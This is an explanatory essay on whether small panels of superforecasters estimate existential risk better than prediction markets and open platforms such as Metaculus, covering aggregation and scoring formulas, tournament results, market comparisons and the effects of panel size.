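# Whether small panels of superforecasters estimate existential risk better than prediction markets and open forecasting platforms

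## The question and the three ways of getting a probability

Existential risk forecasting estimates how likely humanity is to go extinct, or to lose most of its future for good, by some date. Nobody can work this out by counting past cases, so the estimates come from human judgment. People who want one, such as funders or researchers choosing what to work on, have three main sources. They can convene a small panel of people with good forecasting records, often "superforecasters", a label first given to the most accurate participants in a US government tournament. They can read the running estimate on an open platform such as Metaculus, a website where anyone may post probabilities. Or they can look at a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Estimates can differ a good deal depending on who makes them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing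 "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that in a 2022 tournament, the median specialist put human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

Around 2020, a reader who wanted an estimate of existential risk found puzzling forecasts in Metaculus's Ragnarök series, a set of questions about global catastrophes. Users gave a 1% chance that more than 95% of humans would be killed by 2100, but a 2% chance that humans would be extinct by then. Unless humanity died out slowly without anyone being killed, extinction would include those deaths, so it couldn't be more likely. The incentives also looked odd, because the questions resolve only in 2100 and nobody will care about their forecasting score after a catastrophe. The site showed both a median of all users' forecasts and a much lower combined forecast that gave extra weight to users with good records. Perhaps the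 more accurate forecasters had good reason to worry less about extinction, or perhaps whatever makes someone good at near-term forecasting also makes them underrate this kind of disaster. The reader wondered whether a smaller group would do better than either a website or a market.

One forecaster in that online discussion replied that such forecasts are possible but hard, that they "don't work well", and that there are ways to make them slightly better. Shortening the window helps a little, for instance by asking about nuclear war in the next year, though the scoring incentive is still weak for such an unlikely event. Another way is to ask people what probability forecasters will give, five years from now, to a nuclear war by 2100, since that question will have an answer in five years.

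A very active Metaculus user was harsher, saying that the site didn't accept probabilities below 1% at the time and that its users had little practice with small probabilities. The user also said that one of their own comments, which they didn't consider very insightful, had arguably shifted the community's estimates by about 10%. Some people joked about betting low on extinction because nobody would be around to get a bad score if it happened, but another regular thought several of them were serious.

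There were doubts about panels too. The philosopher William MacAskill had predicted that superforecasters, after hearing all the arguments, would end up closer to his own view of the risk than to the median view at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. The forecaster who had given the first answer replied that they could guarantee either result if they were free to choose the five superforecasters. If that is right, a panel's median can depend on who picks its members, so readers need to know who picked them.

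### What the forecasts are about

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A world tyranny that never ended could count, even if billions of people lived under it. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) contains a widely used set of estimates, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". This definition is hard to turn into a forecasting question, because someone has to be able to tell whether the catastrophe has happened.

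Tournament organisers therefore use cruder definitions. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that in 2022 organisers defined extinction as a human population below 5,000 and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. At today's population, such a catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people. The Second World War killed roughly 60 million, under 3% of the people then alive.

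Probability estimates depend partly on how the risk is defined. Ord puts existential catastrophe at about one in six, while the superforecasters put extinction at 1%. Some of that gap, though nobody knows how much, arises because Ord's category is broader than extinction and his estimate runs to 2120 instead of 2100.

### From many opinions to one number

Take a question with a clear answer and a short wait: will any country test a nuclear weapon before the end of next year?

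To get a panel's answer, an organiser picks, say, five forecasters with proven records and asks each for a probability. They reply 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The median is 10% and the mean is 17%, so the organiser already has a decision to make. Many organisers then "extremize" the result, which means pushing it away from 50%. The reasoning is that each member holds only part of the available evidence, and an average of partly informed people comes out too cautious. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd prediction systems*, use this formula:

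p̂ = p̄^a / (p̄^a + (1 − p̄)^a)

Here p̄ is the average forecast, p̂ is the adjusted forecast, and a is an exponent that the researchers fit to past questions. When a = 1, the adjusted forecast equals the average. For teams of superforecasters they found a = 1.32, which would lower the panel's mean from 17% to 11%.

On an open platform, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains, anyone can sign up, post a probability for the nuclear test, argue about it in the comments and revise it later. Metaculus scores each user with a rule meant to reward honest answers. It describes its headline figure, the Community Prediction, as a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Suppose 60 users said 10% in the spring, and 40 others said 30% after satellite pictures showed fresh digging at a test site. The plain median is 10%, but if each recent forecast counts double (an invented weight, for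 illustration), the published number is 30%.

The lower figure the reader noticed was the "Metaculus Prediction", which Metaculus says weights users by past performance and then extremizes the result. Extremizing suggests a more mundane explanation for the gap than either of the reader's. With a = 1.5, the exponent that Atanasov and colleagues fitted for teams of ordinary forecasters, the formula above turns a 2% forecast into 0.3% without any forecaster changing their mind. Metaculus may use a different formula or a smaller exponent, but any extremizing shrinks a small probability, and there is no particular reason to expect an exponent that works well on everyday political questions to be right for extinction.

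Traders in a prediction market buy and sell a contract without having to state a probability. The contract pays $1 if a country tests a weapon before the deadline and nothing otherwise. If it trades at $0.30, observers read that as a probability of about 30%. A trader who believes the chance is 40% expects to gain $0.10 on each contract and buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who believes it is 10% sells.

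This works best with plenty of traders. In the classic design, the continuous double auction, traders deal only with one another, and a bid can sit unanswered. The economist Robin Hanson proposed an alternative in which a computer program always stands ready to trade at a quoted price. For a yes-or-no contract that pays $100, the price of "yes" is

price = $100 × e^(q_yes/b) / (e^(q_yes/b) + e^(q_no/b))

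where q_yes and q_no are the quantities of shares traded on each outcome, and a larger b makes the price harder to move. Atanasov and colleagues describe play-money markets with b set at 250. If the nuclear-test contract opened there at $50, a purchase of 100 "yes" shares would carry the price to $59.87.

Each method weights opinions differently. On a panel, an opinion's weight depends on the organiser's choice of members and formula. On a platform, it depends on whether someone submits a forecast and how recently, and in a market, on how much they are willing to stake. On both panels and platforms, people state probabilities directly and a formula combines them. Researchers call such a system a prediction poll if it also scores each person. Organisers can make either a prediction poll or a market as exclusive or as open as they like.

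### Where superforecasters came from

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting competition from 2011 to 2015. Its programme page, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, describes the aim as finding better ways to elicit, weight and combine the judgments of many analysts. The agency funded five university teams, and the Good Judgment Project won every year. Its organisers describe the project in a book chapter, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). Thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events, ranging from pandemics to the 2012 Russian presidential election.

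Volunteers needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of tests and an hour of training before they started, so they were not a random sample of the public. Those who made at least 25 forecasts received a gift certificate, worth $150 in the first season and $250 after that, regardless of accuracy. Accurate forecasters earned a place on the leaderboard, and the project invited the top 2% in each experimental condition to become superforecasters the next season. It ranked people by their scores in the polls and by their play-money earnings in the markets.

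Any top 2% will include some people who were merely lucky, and their luck should fade the following season. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the project's paper on the group, reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate across a wide range of topics for two years in a row. However, they were working in teams with other superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues list that arrangement among the reasons their project won, along with training, teamwork and the combining formula. The superforecasters' record therefore reflects a good deal of help as well as talent, and an organiser who hires five of them and collects their answers by email does not reproduce all the conditions behind it.

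### How forecasts earn a score

The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between forecast and outcome across all possible answers. Someone who gave the nuclear test a 40% chance scores 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 if no test takes place, and 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 if one does. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast that is certain and wrong scores 2. A 50% forecast scores 0.5 whatever happens.

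The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The same 40% forecast scores −0.51 if there is no test and −0.92 if there is. The best possible score is again zero, but there is no worst possible score. Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

Brier and logarithmic scores diverge near zero, where extinction forecasts fall. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 1.96 and 2.00, although the second forecaster thought the event a hundred times less likely. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. For this reason, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends logarithmic scoring for such questions. If a forecaster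 calls something impossible and it happens, good forecasts on many later questions can offset the Brier score of 2, but not the logarithmic penalty, which is infinite.

A single score mixes two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and what happens. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 100 events a 10% chance each, about ten occur. Calibration can be easy to achieve, because if one question in ten comes true, a person who always says 10% is perfectly calibrated, even though their forecasts are useless for telling which events are more likely. Discrimination is the ability to tell apart the events that will happen from those that won't. A forecaster who gives an average of 60% to the former and 5% to the latter discriminates well.

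### Three questions in one

Comparing a small group of superforecasters with a prediction market or an open forecasting platform involves several questions, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

An experimenter can test whether selected people forecast better than unselected ones by having both groups use the same system, as Atanasov and colleagues did in the tournament's last season. Crowds of superforecasters beat crowds more than three times their size in both a poll and a market, with Brier scores about a fifth lower.

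Polls and markets differ in how they collect and combine forecasts. Karger and colleagues preferred polls for existential risk partly because polls had done better on questions that took months or years to resolve, and partly because they thought polls were better at identifying skilled forecasters. Later results from Atanasov and colleagues weaken both reasons, at least for questions that resolve quickly. With Hanson's automated trader in the market, the difference between polls and markets was too small to distinguish from chance, and top performers from the markets went on to forecast as well as top performers from the polls. Among lower-ranked forecasters, results were more consistent from one season to the next in polls than in markets. If a panel beats a market, the reason could therefore be entirely the people on the panel.

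It is also unclear whether any of this skill carries over to events that nobody can score in time. The median question in the tournament stayed open for 82 days, and the wait until 2100 is more than 300 times as long. In the analysis by Atanasov and colleagues, the superforecasters' whole advantage lay in discrimination, which can only be measured with some events that happened and some that did not. Human extinction has never happened, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) accept in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal account of the 2022 tournament, that even skilled forecasters are limited in what they can do with rare or unprecedented events. On 38 of that tournament's shorter questions that have since come due, superforecasters did no better overall than the specialists, though both groups comfortably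 beat educated members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

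## What choosing forecasters by track record adds

The early published results on superforecasters came from people working in teams in a prediction poll, so it was unclear how much of their accuracy came from the forecasters and how much from the system they worked in. Atanasov and colleagues separated the two using data from the tournament's fourth and last season. They compared four crowds on the same 136 questions: superforecasters in a poll, superforecasters in a market, ordinary participants in a poll, and ordinary participants in a market.

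The superforecaster poll had 139 members in ten teams. Teammates could share information, but each person gave their own probability. To combine the answers, the researchers dropped older forecasts, gave more weight to people with better records, and moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. The most accurate superforecaster counted about 13 times as much as the median one. The superforecaster market had 122 traders, who worked alone and started with $10,000 each in play money. The price at midnight counted as the market's forecast for that day. The ordinary crowds used the same two systems.

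| System | Ordinary crowd | Superforecasters | Reduction in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) | 20% |
| Team poll | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) | 23% |

Across both systems, selection lowered the Brier score by about 0.045, or 21%, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries. On yes-or-no questions, the ordinary poll scored about the same as someone who always gave 68% to the outcome that went on to happen, and the superforecaster poll about the same as someone who always gave it 72%. This improvement is useful but modest. Logarithmic scores produced the same ranking, with slightly smaller gaps.

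Selecting forecasters also improved accuracy more than weighting and adjusting their forecasts did. A plain average of the superforecasters' latest forecasts scored 0.166, better than the ordinary poll's 0.203 with all the weighting and adjustment.

Polls beat markets by 0.015, with a standard error of 0.010, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from a poll lead of 0.035 to a market lead of 0.005. The two systems were "statistically tied" because 136 questions were too few to tell which was better, not necessarily because they are equally good. Some of the gap came from an adjustment that only the polls received. When the researchers extremized the superforecaster market's prices as well, its score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, close to the poll's 0.156.

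### What else set the superforecasters apart

The superforecasters differed from the ordinary crowd in more than talent. All of them had at least one season's experience, while 62% of the ordinary participants had joined that year. The project had paid for superforecasters to attend workshops, and on average they answered more than 70% of the available questions and made over five forecasts on each. An ordinary crowd with the same experience and diligence might have closed part of the gap. But teamwork can't explain the market result, because the superforecasters in the market traded individually.

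The comparison between polls and markets has a different weakness. The project assigned ordinary participants at random but let returning superforecasters choose a system, and 85 of the 107 chose the poll. In the previous season, returning superforecasters had scored about 0.025 better than those newly promoted from the independent polls. The superforecaster poll therefore had more of the people with the longest records, yet it still didn't clearly beat the market. Atanasov and colleagues think random assignment probably wouldn't have changed the overall conclusion, because the market would have needed a swing of about 25% in relative scores to be significantly ahead.

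### Why the kind of market matters

Earlier work from the same project had favoured polls more strongly. For *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Atanasov and other project members randomly assigned more than 2,400 participants to markets or polls and compared their forecasts on 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than a plain average of the poll forecasts. But team polls beat the market once the researchers favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and recalibrated the result. The analysis excluded superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

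The market in that experiment was a continuous double auction, where traders can deal only with one another. Suppose a contract pays $100 if a nuclear test occurs, the highest offer to buy is $20, the lowest offer to sell is $45, and the last trade was at $30, three weeks ago. A trader whose new information puts the chance at 35% won't buy at $45 or sell at $20. They can post their own offer, but observers still see a price of $30 until somebody accepts that offer.

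Hanson's automated market maker removes the waiting, because the program is always ready to trade. Its price formula, given earlier, also determines what a trader gains or loses by moving the price. If a trader buys "yes" shares and moves the implied probability from p₀ to p₁, their profit is

if the event happens: $100 × b × ln(p₁ / p₀)

if it does not: $100 × b × ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))

With b at 250, as in the tournament, moving the price from $50 to $59.87 costs about $5,500, more than half of a trader's starting money. The trader gains about $4,500 if the event happens and loses about $5,500 if it doesn't. The expressions have the same form as the logarithmic score, and each trader receives the score of the price they leave minus the score of the price they found. A trader who cares only about expected profit, and has enough money, does best by moving the price to their own probability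 and stopping there, which they can do even if nobody else is trading that day.

In the third season the project randomly assigned 664 people to the double auction and 679 to the automated market, and added more traders later. Over 147 questions the automated market scored 14% better than the double auction (0.211 against 0.245, where lower is better). Atanasov and colleagues found that the double auction did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders, although the gap between the two designs was only weakly related to the number of traders overall. The double auction also trailed most soon after a question opened, and the two designs scored almost the same just before the question resolved.

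A likely reason is that traders prefer to put their money into questions that will pay out soon. A question with months to run attracts few offers, which discourages other traders. This helps to reconcile the two comparisons of polls with markets. In the 2017 paper, the polls had their biggest lead at the start of long questions, when a double auction is likely to have the fewest offers. With the automated trader in place, most of the polls' lead disappeared.

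Even so, prices can leave out some of what traders believe. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) asked traders to state their own probability each time they placed a trade, so the same people produced both the market price and the stated beliefs. Combining the stated beliefs using algorithms that had already worked well elsewhere gave forecasts at least as accurate as the price. Adding the stated beliefs to the price gave significantly better forecasts than the price alone.

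Markets have done somewhat better than surveys at forecasting whether scientific findings will replicate. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers first answered a survey about published findings and then traded on the same findings for up to two weeks. The markets used Hanson's design, and traders could convert their winnings into money. If a probability of at least 50% counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right about 75 of 103 findings (73%) and the surveys about 68 (66%), a difference that chance could easily explain. On a finer measure, the average distance between forecast and outcome, the markets had a smaller error (0.384 against 0.423), and the difference was statistically significant.

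The traders had extra time and could watch the price move, so this doesn't quite compare two ways of asking the same people. Part of the market's lead also came from averaging the survey answers, which kept the survey's forecasts close to 50%. When the researchers instead counted each answer as a vote for or against replication and used the share of votes in favour as the forecast, the survey's error fell to 0.39, nearly level with the market's. As in the 2017 experiment, the market beat a simple average by much more than it beat a better way of combining the answers.

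### How reliably a tournament finds talent

Choosing people by track record works only if the record reflects skill. Atanasov and colleagues checked how well ordinary participants' rankings in one season predicted their rankings in the next, and found a correlation of 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets. A poll forecaster at the 90th percentile one year could expect to rank at about the 65th the next, and a market trader at about the 58th. The correlations indicate some skill and a lot of luck. They exclude people promoted to superforecaster, which may have made the rankings look less stable than they were.

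Luck can matter more in markets than in polls because a single big bet can decide whether a trader has a good or bad season. In a poll, a forecaster's Brier score on any one question can't be worse than 2, and the project averaged each person's scores over all the questions.

This difference didn't appear among the superforecasters. In the third season they all worked in the same poll, so the researchers could compare those promoted for their market profits with those promoted for their poll scores. The two groups were about equally accurate, but only 21 people were newly promoted from the markets, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference.

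Someone assembling a panel can find good forecasters on either kind of leaderboard if it covers enough questions. The tournament asked between 85 and 147 questions a season, and superforecasters who had kept their status for a year did better than new ones. Correctly forecasting a handful of events is much weaker evidence of skill.

### Better at sorting, no better calibrated

The Brier score can be split into three parts:

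Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on the questions and was 0.61 for all four crowds. To calculate the other two parts, researchers group together all the forecasts that gave the same probability. For yes-or-no questions,

calibration error = 2 × Σ wₖ(fₖ − oₖ)²

discrimination = 2 × Σ wₖ(oₖ − ō)²

where wₖ is the share of forecasts in group k, fₖ is the probability those forecasts gave, oₖ is the fraction of those events that happened, and ō is the fraction of all events that happened.

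The superforecasters' whole advantage over the ordinary crowd lay in discrimination. They scored 0.44 in the polls, against 0.37 for the crowd, and 0.43 in the markets, against 0.38. Calibration errors in the polls were nearly identical, at 0.009 for the superforecasters and 0.008 for the crowd. In the markets the superforecasters did slightly worse, at 0.021 against 0.011.

The discrimination that set superforecasters apart says little about whether their probability of extinction is right, because the stated probability, fₖ, doesn't appear in the formula for discrimination. Two panels could sort a large set of possible disasters into exactly the same groups, with one giving the least likely group a probability of 1% and the other giving it 6%. Their discrimination would be identical, even though they disagreed sixfold about the risk, as the superforecasters and specialists did about extinction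 in the 2022 tournament. If 1% were correct, the second panel's error would add at most 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to its Brier score, about a ninth of the advantage that superforecasters had over ordinary crowds.

Good discrimination may still help forecasters rank threats, which is useful to a funder choosing between work on pandemics and work on nuclear war. It can also help with a single forecast, because a forecaster has to recognise what kind of event they are dealing with before choosing a probability. But the tournament's questions were mostly about geopolitics, economics and public health, and half of them ran for between 40 and 153 days. They gave little practice in telling a one-in-a-hundred event from a one-in-ten-thousand event. Atanasov and colleagues leave rare events and long-term trends to future research.

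The calibration figures are also for whole crowds, and in the polls the researchers had already adjusted the crowds' forecasts with a formula fitted to earlier seasons. Even if the adjusted crowds were equally well calibrated, an individual superforecaster may be better calibrated than an individual ordinary participant. That would matter for a panel of five whose forecasts are not adjusted.

Much of the recent praise for prediction markets has been for their calibration. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, reports on a study of about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Overall, events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, argues that calibration is a poor reason to admire markets, since even useless forecasts can be perfectly calibrated.

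That objection is fair when the aim is to pick winners. But somebody who wants a single probability for extinction needs that number to be accurate, and has only one event to consider. Calibration over a million mostly everyday questions doesn't show that it is accurate either. The study found systematic over- or underestimation in some highly consequential areas, and an average over the whole scale can hide a large proportional error near zero.

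The replication forecasts had the same problem on a smaller scale. With both methods, researchers separated strong findings from weak ones in their own field fairly well. Of the 31 findings that the market predicted would fail, only three replicated. But the average market price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate and the average survey answer implied 61%, while only 49% did. Some of the failed replications may have been false negatives, which would make the overestimate smaller.

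### What real money changes

The tournament's markets used play money, so their tie with the polls may understate how accurate real-money markets can be. Research reviewed in *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that play-money markets have forecast sports about as well as real-money ones, but that real money has improved accuracy on other kinds of events. In one experiment on Manifold, a play-money site, randomly placed trades shifted prices for weeks, so informed traders evidently didn't correct them quickly. The shifts were larger in markets with fewer traders and less volume.

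The 2024 US elections were a much larger test of real-money markets. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) compared market prices with forecasts from poll-based statistical models. Kalshi, one of the exchanges compared, supplied its trading data for the study. Crane and Strumpf used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, so a constant 50% forecast scores 0.25. Over the last month of the presidential race, the four markets without tight betting limits scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and the three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219.

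The presidential result is less impressive than it looks because it rests on one election. Kalshi's prices gave Donald Trump about a 57% chance on average, and the models gave him about 50%. If Kamala Harris had won, Kalshi would have scored roughly 0.33 and the models roughly 0.25, so the models would have done better. The nineteen Senate races are a broader test, and the differences were smaller there. Kalshi scored 0.090, and the two models that covered those races scored 0.094 and 0.108.

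Kalshi did worse where little money was at stake. Its contracts on 24 House districts opened six days before the election and drew only $236,000 in total. They scored 0.241, worse than the 0.192 for the model published by the website FiveThirtyEight. Crane and Strumpf caution that the House sample is too small to tell whether the thin market or chance explains the result.

The Kalshi trading data also complicate the contrast between a select panel and an open market. Anyone eligible could trade, but people who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume. Those with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% and earned the highest returns of any group. People who made a single trade had the lowest returns and much less influence on the price. A busy market therefore also selects forecasters, because people who commit a lot of money have more influence on the price, and those who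 keep losing it will eventually have to stop. An organiser who picks a panel by past accuracy makes this selection deliberately, and may do it better or worse than a market does through profit and loss.

Markets do particularly well on questions that recur often. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, found that Kalshi prices beat the best public forecast in six of seven American cities. Across all seven, the market's error was about 10% lower by the end of the first hour of trading. Temperature traders learn the outcome every day, so they can quickly see whether their methods work.

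The record on economic data is less one-sided. According to *Can prediction markets predict?*, an article in an investment newsletter, Anthony Diercks, Jared Katz and Jonathan Wright found Kalshi's forecasts unbiased and informative but not necessarily better than professional surveys or financial markets. Servan-Schreiber (2026) bases the title claim of *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* on 1,141 of Hypermind's own markets over twelve years, but platforms that ask different questions are hard to rank by their average scores.

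### Superforecasters against Polymarket

None of those studies compared superforecasters with a real-money market. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has published two comparisons with Polymarket, and both favoured its own forecasters.

The more recent one covers 16 US Senate races in November 2026. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports an average Brier score of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, based on forecasts from the day before the election. The company published those figures while the Alaska race was still undecided, assuming that Mary Peltola would win, which she did (CBS News, *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election*, 2026).

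Sixteen races are very few for a gap this small. In Iowa, the only state where the two sources favoured different candidates, superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%, and he won. If he had lost, the overall gap would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. As a rough guide, if the gaps between forecasts vary as much from race to race as they did from question to question in the 2024 experiment's tournament, the standard error for 16 races would be about 0.02, which is larger than the whole gap. The races also weren't independent, since a national swing towards one party would help whichever source had leaned that way.

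The other comparison covers 25 interest-rate decisions by the US, European, British and Japanese central banks. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski, who works for Good Judgment, compared superforecasters' and Polymarket's daily forecasts of whether each bank would raise, hold or cut its rate. Superforecasters had the better score on 76% of the 1,756 daily forecasts. After averaging within each meeting, so that long-running questions didn't dominate, they scored 0.102 and Polymarket 0.126. Karvetski used every day on which both had a forecast, so the result doesn't come from selecting days when superforecasters did well. But Good Judgment chose the subject, and it already advertised a record of beating futures markets on interest-rate decisions.

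In a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), Aaron Brown reworked the central-bank comparison as a betting exercise. A trader who bought whenever the superforecasters' probability was above Polymarket's price, and sold whenever it was below, would have made $477 on 6,393 one-dollar bets, a return of about 7.5%. That is a respectable edge, but the bets all covered the same 25 meetings, so they amount to far fewer than 6,393 separate tests. Brown also found that a blend with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters and 40% on the market beat either one alone, so the market prices still added useful information. Both sources did badly at the ends of the scale. Events to which they gave less than a 20% chance almost never happened, which suggests that both set low probabilities too high, though 25 meetings gave unlikely events few chances to occur.

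## How panel size, membership and averaging change the answer

The superforecaster crowds that did well in the tournament had more than 100 members each. Someone who wants to know the probability of extinction is more likely to hire five or ten people. How much less accurate the smaller panel is depends largely on whether its members tend to make the same mistakes.

### Why a few forecasters can be enough

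Take a forecaster's error to be the gap between their probability and the best probability anyone could give on the available evidence. Suppose everyone's errors have the same variance, s², and any two people's errors have a correlation of r. The sum of n errors then has a variance of ns² + n(n − 1)rs². Averaging divides the sum by n and its variance by n², which leaves

error variance of the average = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

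Only the second term in the brackets shrinks as the panel grows. With r = 0.5, a single forecaster has an error variance of s², three have 0.67s², five have 0.60s² and twelve have 0.54s². A crowd of 430 has 0.50s², so going from 12 people to 430 removes only about 7.5% of the remaining variance. The same step would remove 97% of it if the errors were independent, but they aren't when people read the same news and reports.

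A small panel can therefore make up for its size with modestly greater skill. At r = 0.5, five people beat 430 if each of the five has an error variance at least 17% lower than the typical crowd member's. But one organiser may pick people who think alike. If the five panellists' errors have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, their error variance must be 34% lower to beat the same crowd.

Atanasov and colleagues tested how the number of superforecasters in the team poll affected its accuracy. They repeatedly drew two to nine of the ten teams and took a plain average of the members' forecasts. They kept teams whole because teammates shared information, while competing teams had a reason not to. All ten teams together had a Brier score of 0.166. With only two teams, or 24 to 28 people, the score was at worst 0.176 on average, which is 6% higher. All ten different pairs they drew beat the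 ordinary crowd of 430, even after that crowd's forecasts were weighted and extremized.

The test stops at two teams, so it doesn't show how five people would have done. Its participants had also spent months discussing the questions with about a dozen teammates, which a panel of five strangers cannot do.

### Picking the few

More direct evidence on very small groups comes from tasks other than forecasting world events. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, compared three strategies: following the person with the best record, averaging a few people with good records, and averaging everyone. They tested these on 40 sets of laboratory estimates of quantities such as distances, prices and temperatures, and on about 28,000 forecasts by professional economists of six US economic indicators. The table gives each strategy's error as a fraction of the average individual's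 error. The small-crowd figures are averages over groups of two to ten people.

| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Best person on the last question | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best person on the record so far | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Small crowd, chosen on the last question | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Small crowd, chosen on the record so far | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |

Small crowds clearly beat the single best person but mostly tied with the full average. The only statistically clear win over that average in the table is the 0.74 for economists. Crowds of particular sizes did better: three economists chosen on their latest results were enough to beat the whole panel, while in the laboratory data it took seven people chosen on their full record.

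Relying on the top-ranked forecaster does badly because rankings are partly luck. In January 2006 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sung Won Sohn had been the most accurate of about 50 economists over the previous six months. Over the next six months, Sohn's forecasts of growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd. Averaging the top few forecasters reduces this risk, but two may be too few. Mannes and colleagues studied a panel of 11 economists forecasting a US interest rate. Combining the forecasts of the two who had been most accurate in the previous round gave an average error of 0.51, compared with 0.47 for the top three, 0.46 for the top six and 0.48 for all 11.

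*The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* (Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, 2014) is a much larger study of fantasy football, a game in which people pick real players and score points when those players do well. The researchers collected the scores of about 2.5 million participants in the English Premier League's game, along with every weekly choice made by 100,000 of them, and counted each choice of a player as a vote. Participants' experience and past rankings explained 23% of the variation in their later scores, so some were more skilled than others. Smaller crowds of people with high predicted scores beat the whole crowd. The researchers identified these people from earlier seasons, which matters because it is easy to find a winning subgroup in any large crowd once the results are in.

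These studies support panels of three to ten people when the organiser can rank candidates by their record on the same task. The economists had records on the indicators they were forecasting, and fantasy football players get feedback 38 times a season. Nobody has a record on extinction, so the organiser has to assume that people who forecast elections and ceasefires well will also forecast extinction well. Without a relevant record, people tend to judge expertise by poor signs, such as confidence and talkativeness.

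### The case for a more varied panel

Writers have also long argued for big, mixed crowds. James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds* is subtitled "Why the Many Are Smarter Than the Few", and the social scientist Scott Page stresses diversity over individual ability. Atanasov and colleagues also cite Anita Woolley and others, who found that how equally members contributed predicted a group's collective intelligence better than the members' IQs did.

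The formula above is compatible with both views, because accuracy lowers s² and diversity lowers r. Suppose a panel has five members, each with an error variance of 1, and their errors have pairwise correlations of 0.5. The variance of their average is 0.60. Adding a sixth member just like them lowers the variance to 0.58, while adding a weaker forecaster, with an error variance of 1.5 but errors unrelated to the others', lowers it to 0.46. The weaker forecaster is therefore the better addition if their errors are unrelated to the others', but an organiser needs a fair number of past forecasts to estimate whether they are.

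The superforecaster results show that selecting forecasters improved accuracy on geopolitical questions, but not that the same balance between selection and diversity is right for extinction questions, where everyone may be relying on the same few arguments. Karger and colleagues list two related unsolved problems for existential risk tournaments, which are how best to mix superforecasters and specialists and how much diversity of viewpoint to aim for.

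The formula also leaves out shared bias. If all the members lean the same way by an average amount b, the expected squared error of their average forecast is

b² + s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

and b² stays the same however many people join. Goldstein and colleagues accordingly list the absence of a systematic bias among the conditions for a wise crowd. Imagine that the best available estimate of some risk is 1% but forecasters of a certain background tend to say 6%. A panel of 500 of them will settle more firmly on 6% than a panel of five, and the larger panel may look more trustworthy for it. On questions that resolve every few months, an organiser can notice the bias and correct for it. On extinction, the only visible sign may be that another panel gives a very different answer.

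### Panels that disagree about AI

Forecasters have given very different estimates of the risk from AI. According to The Irish Times, nine "expert forecasters" in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave about a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, interviewed by the newspaper, thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but she takes the spread as evidence that "we are clueless" and that such forecasts tell us little about the world.

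Some of the gap comes from the different end dates. If the nine thought the risk was the same every year, 30.5% by 2200 would mean about 15% by 2100, which is still seven times the superforecasters' figure. The dates would explain the whole gap only if the nine put about 28 of their 30.5 percentage points after 2100.

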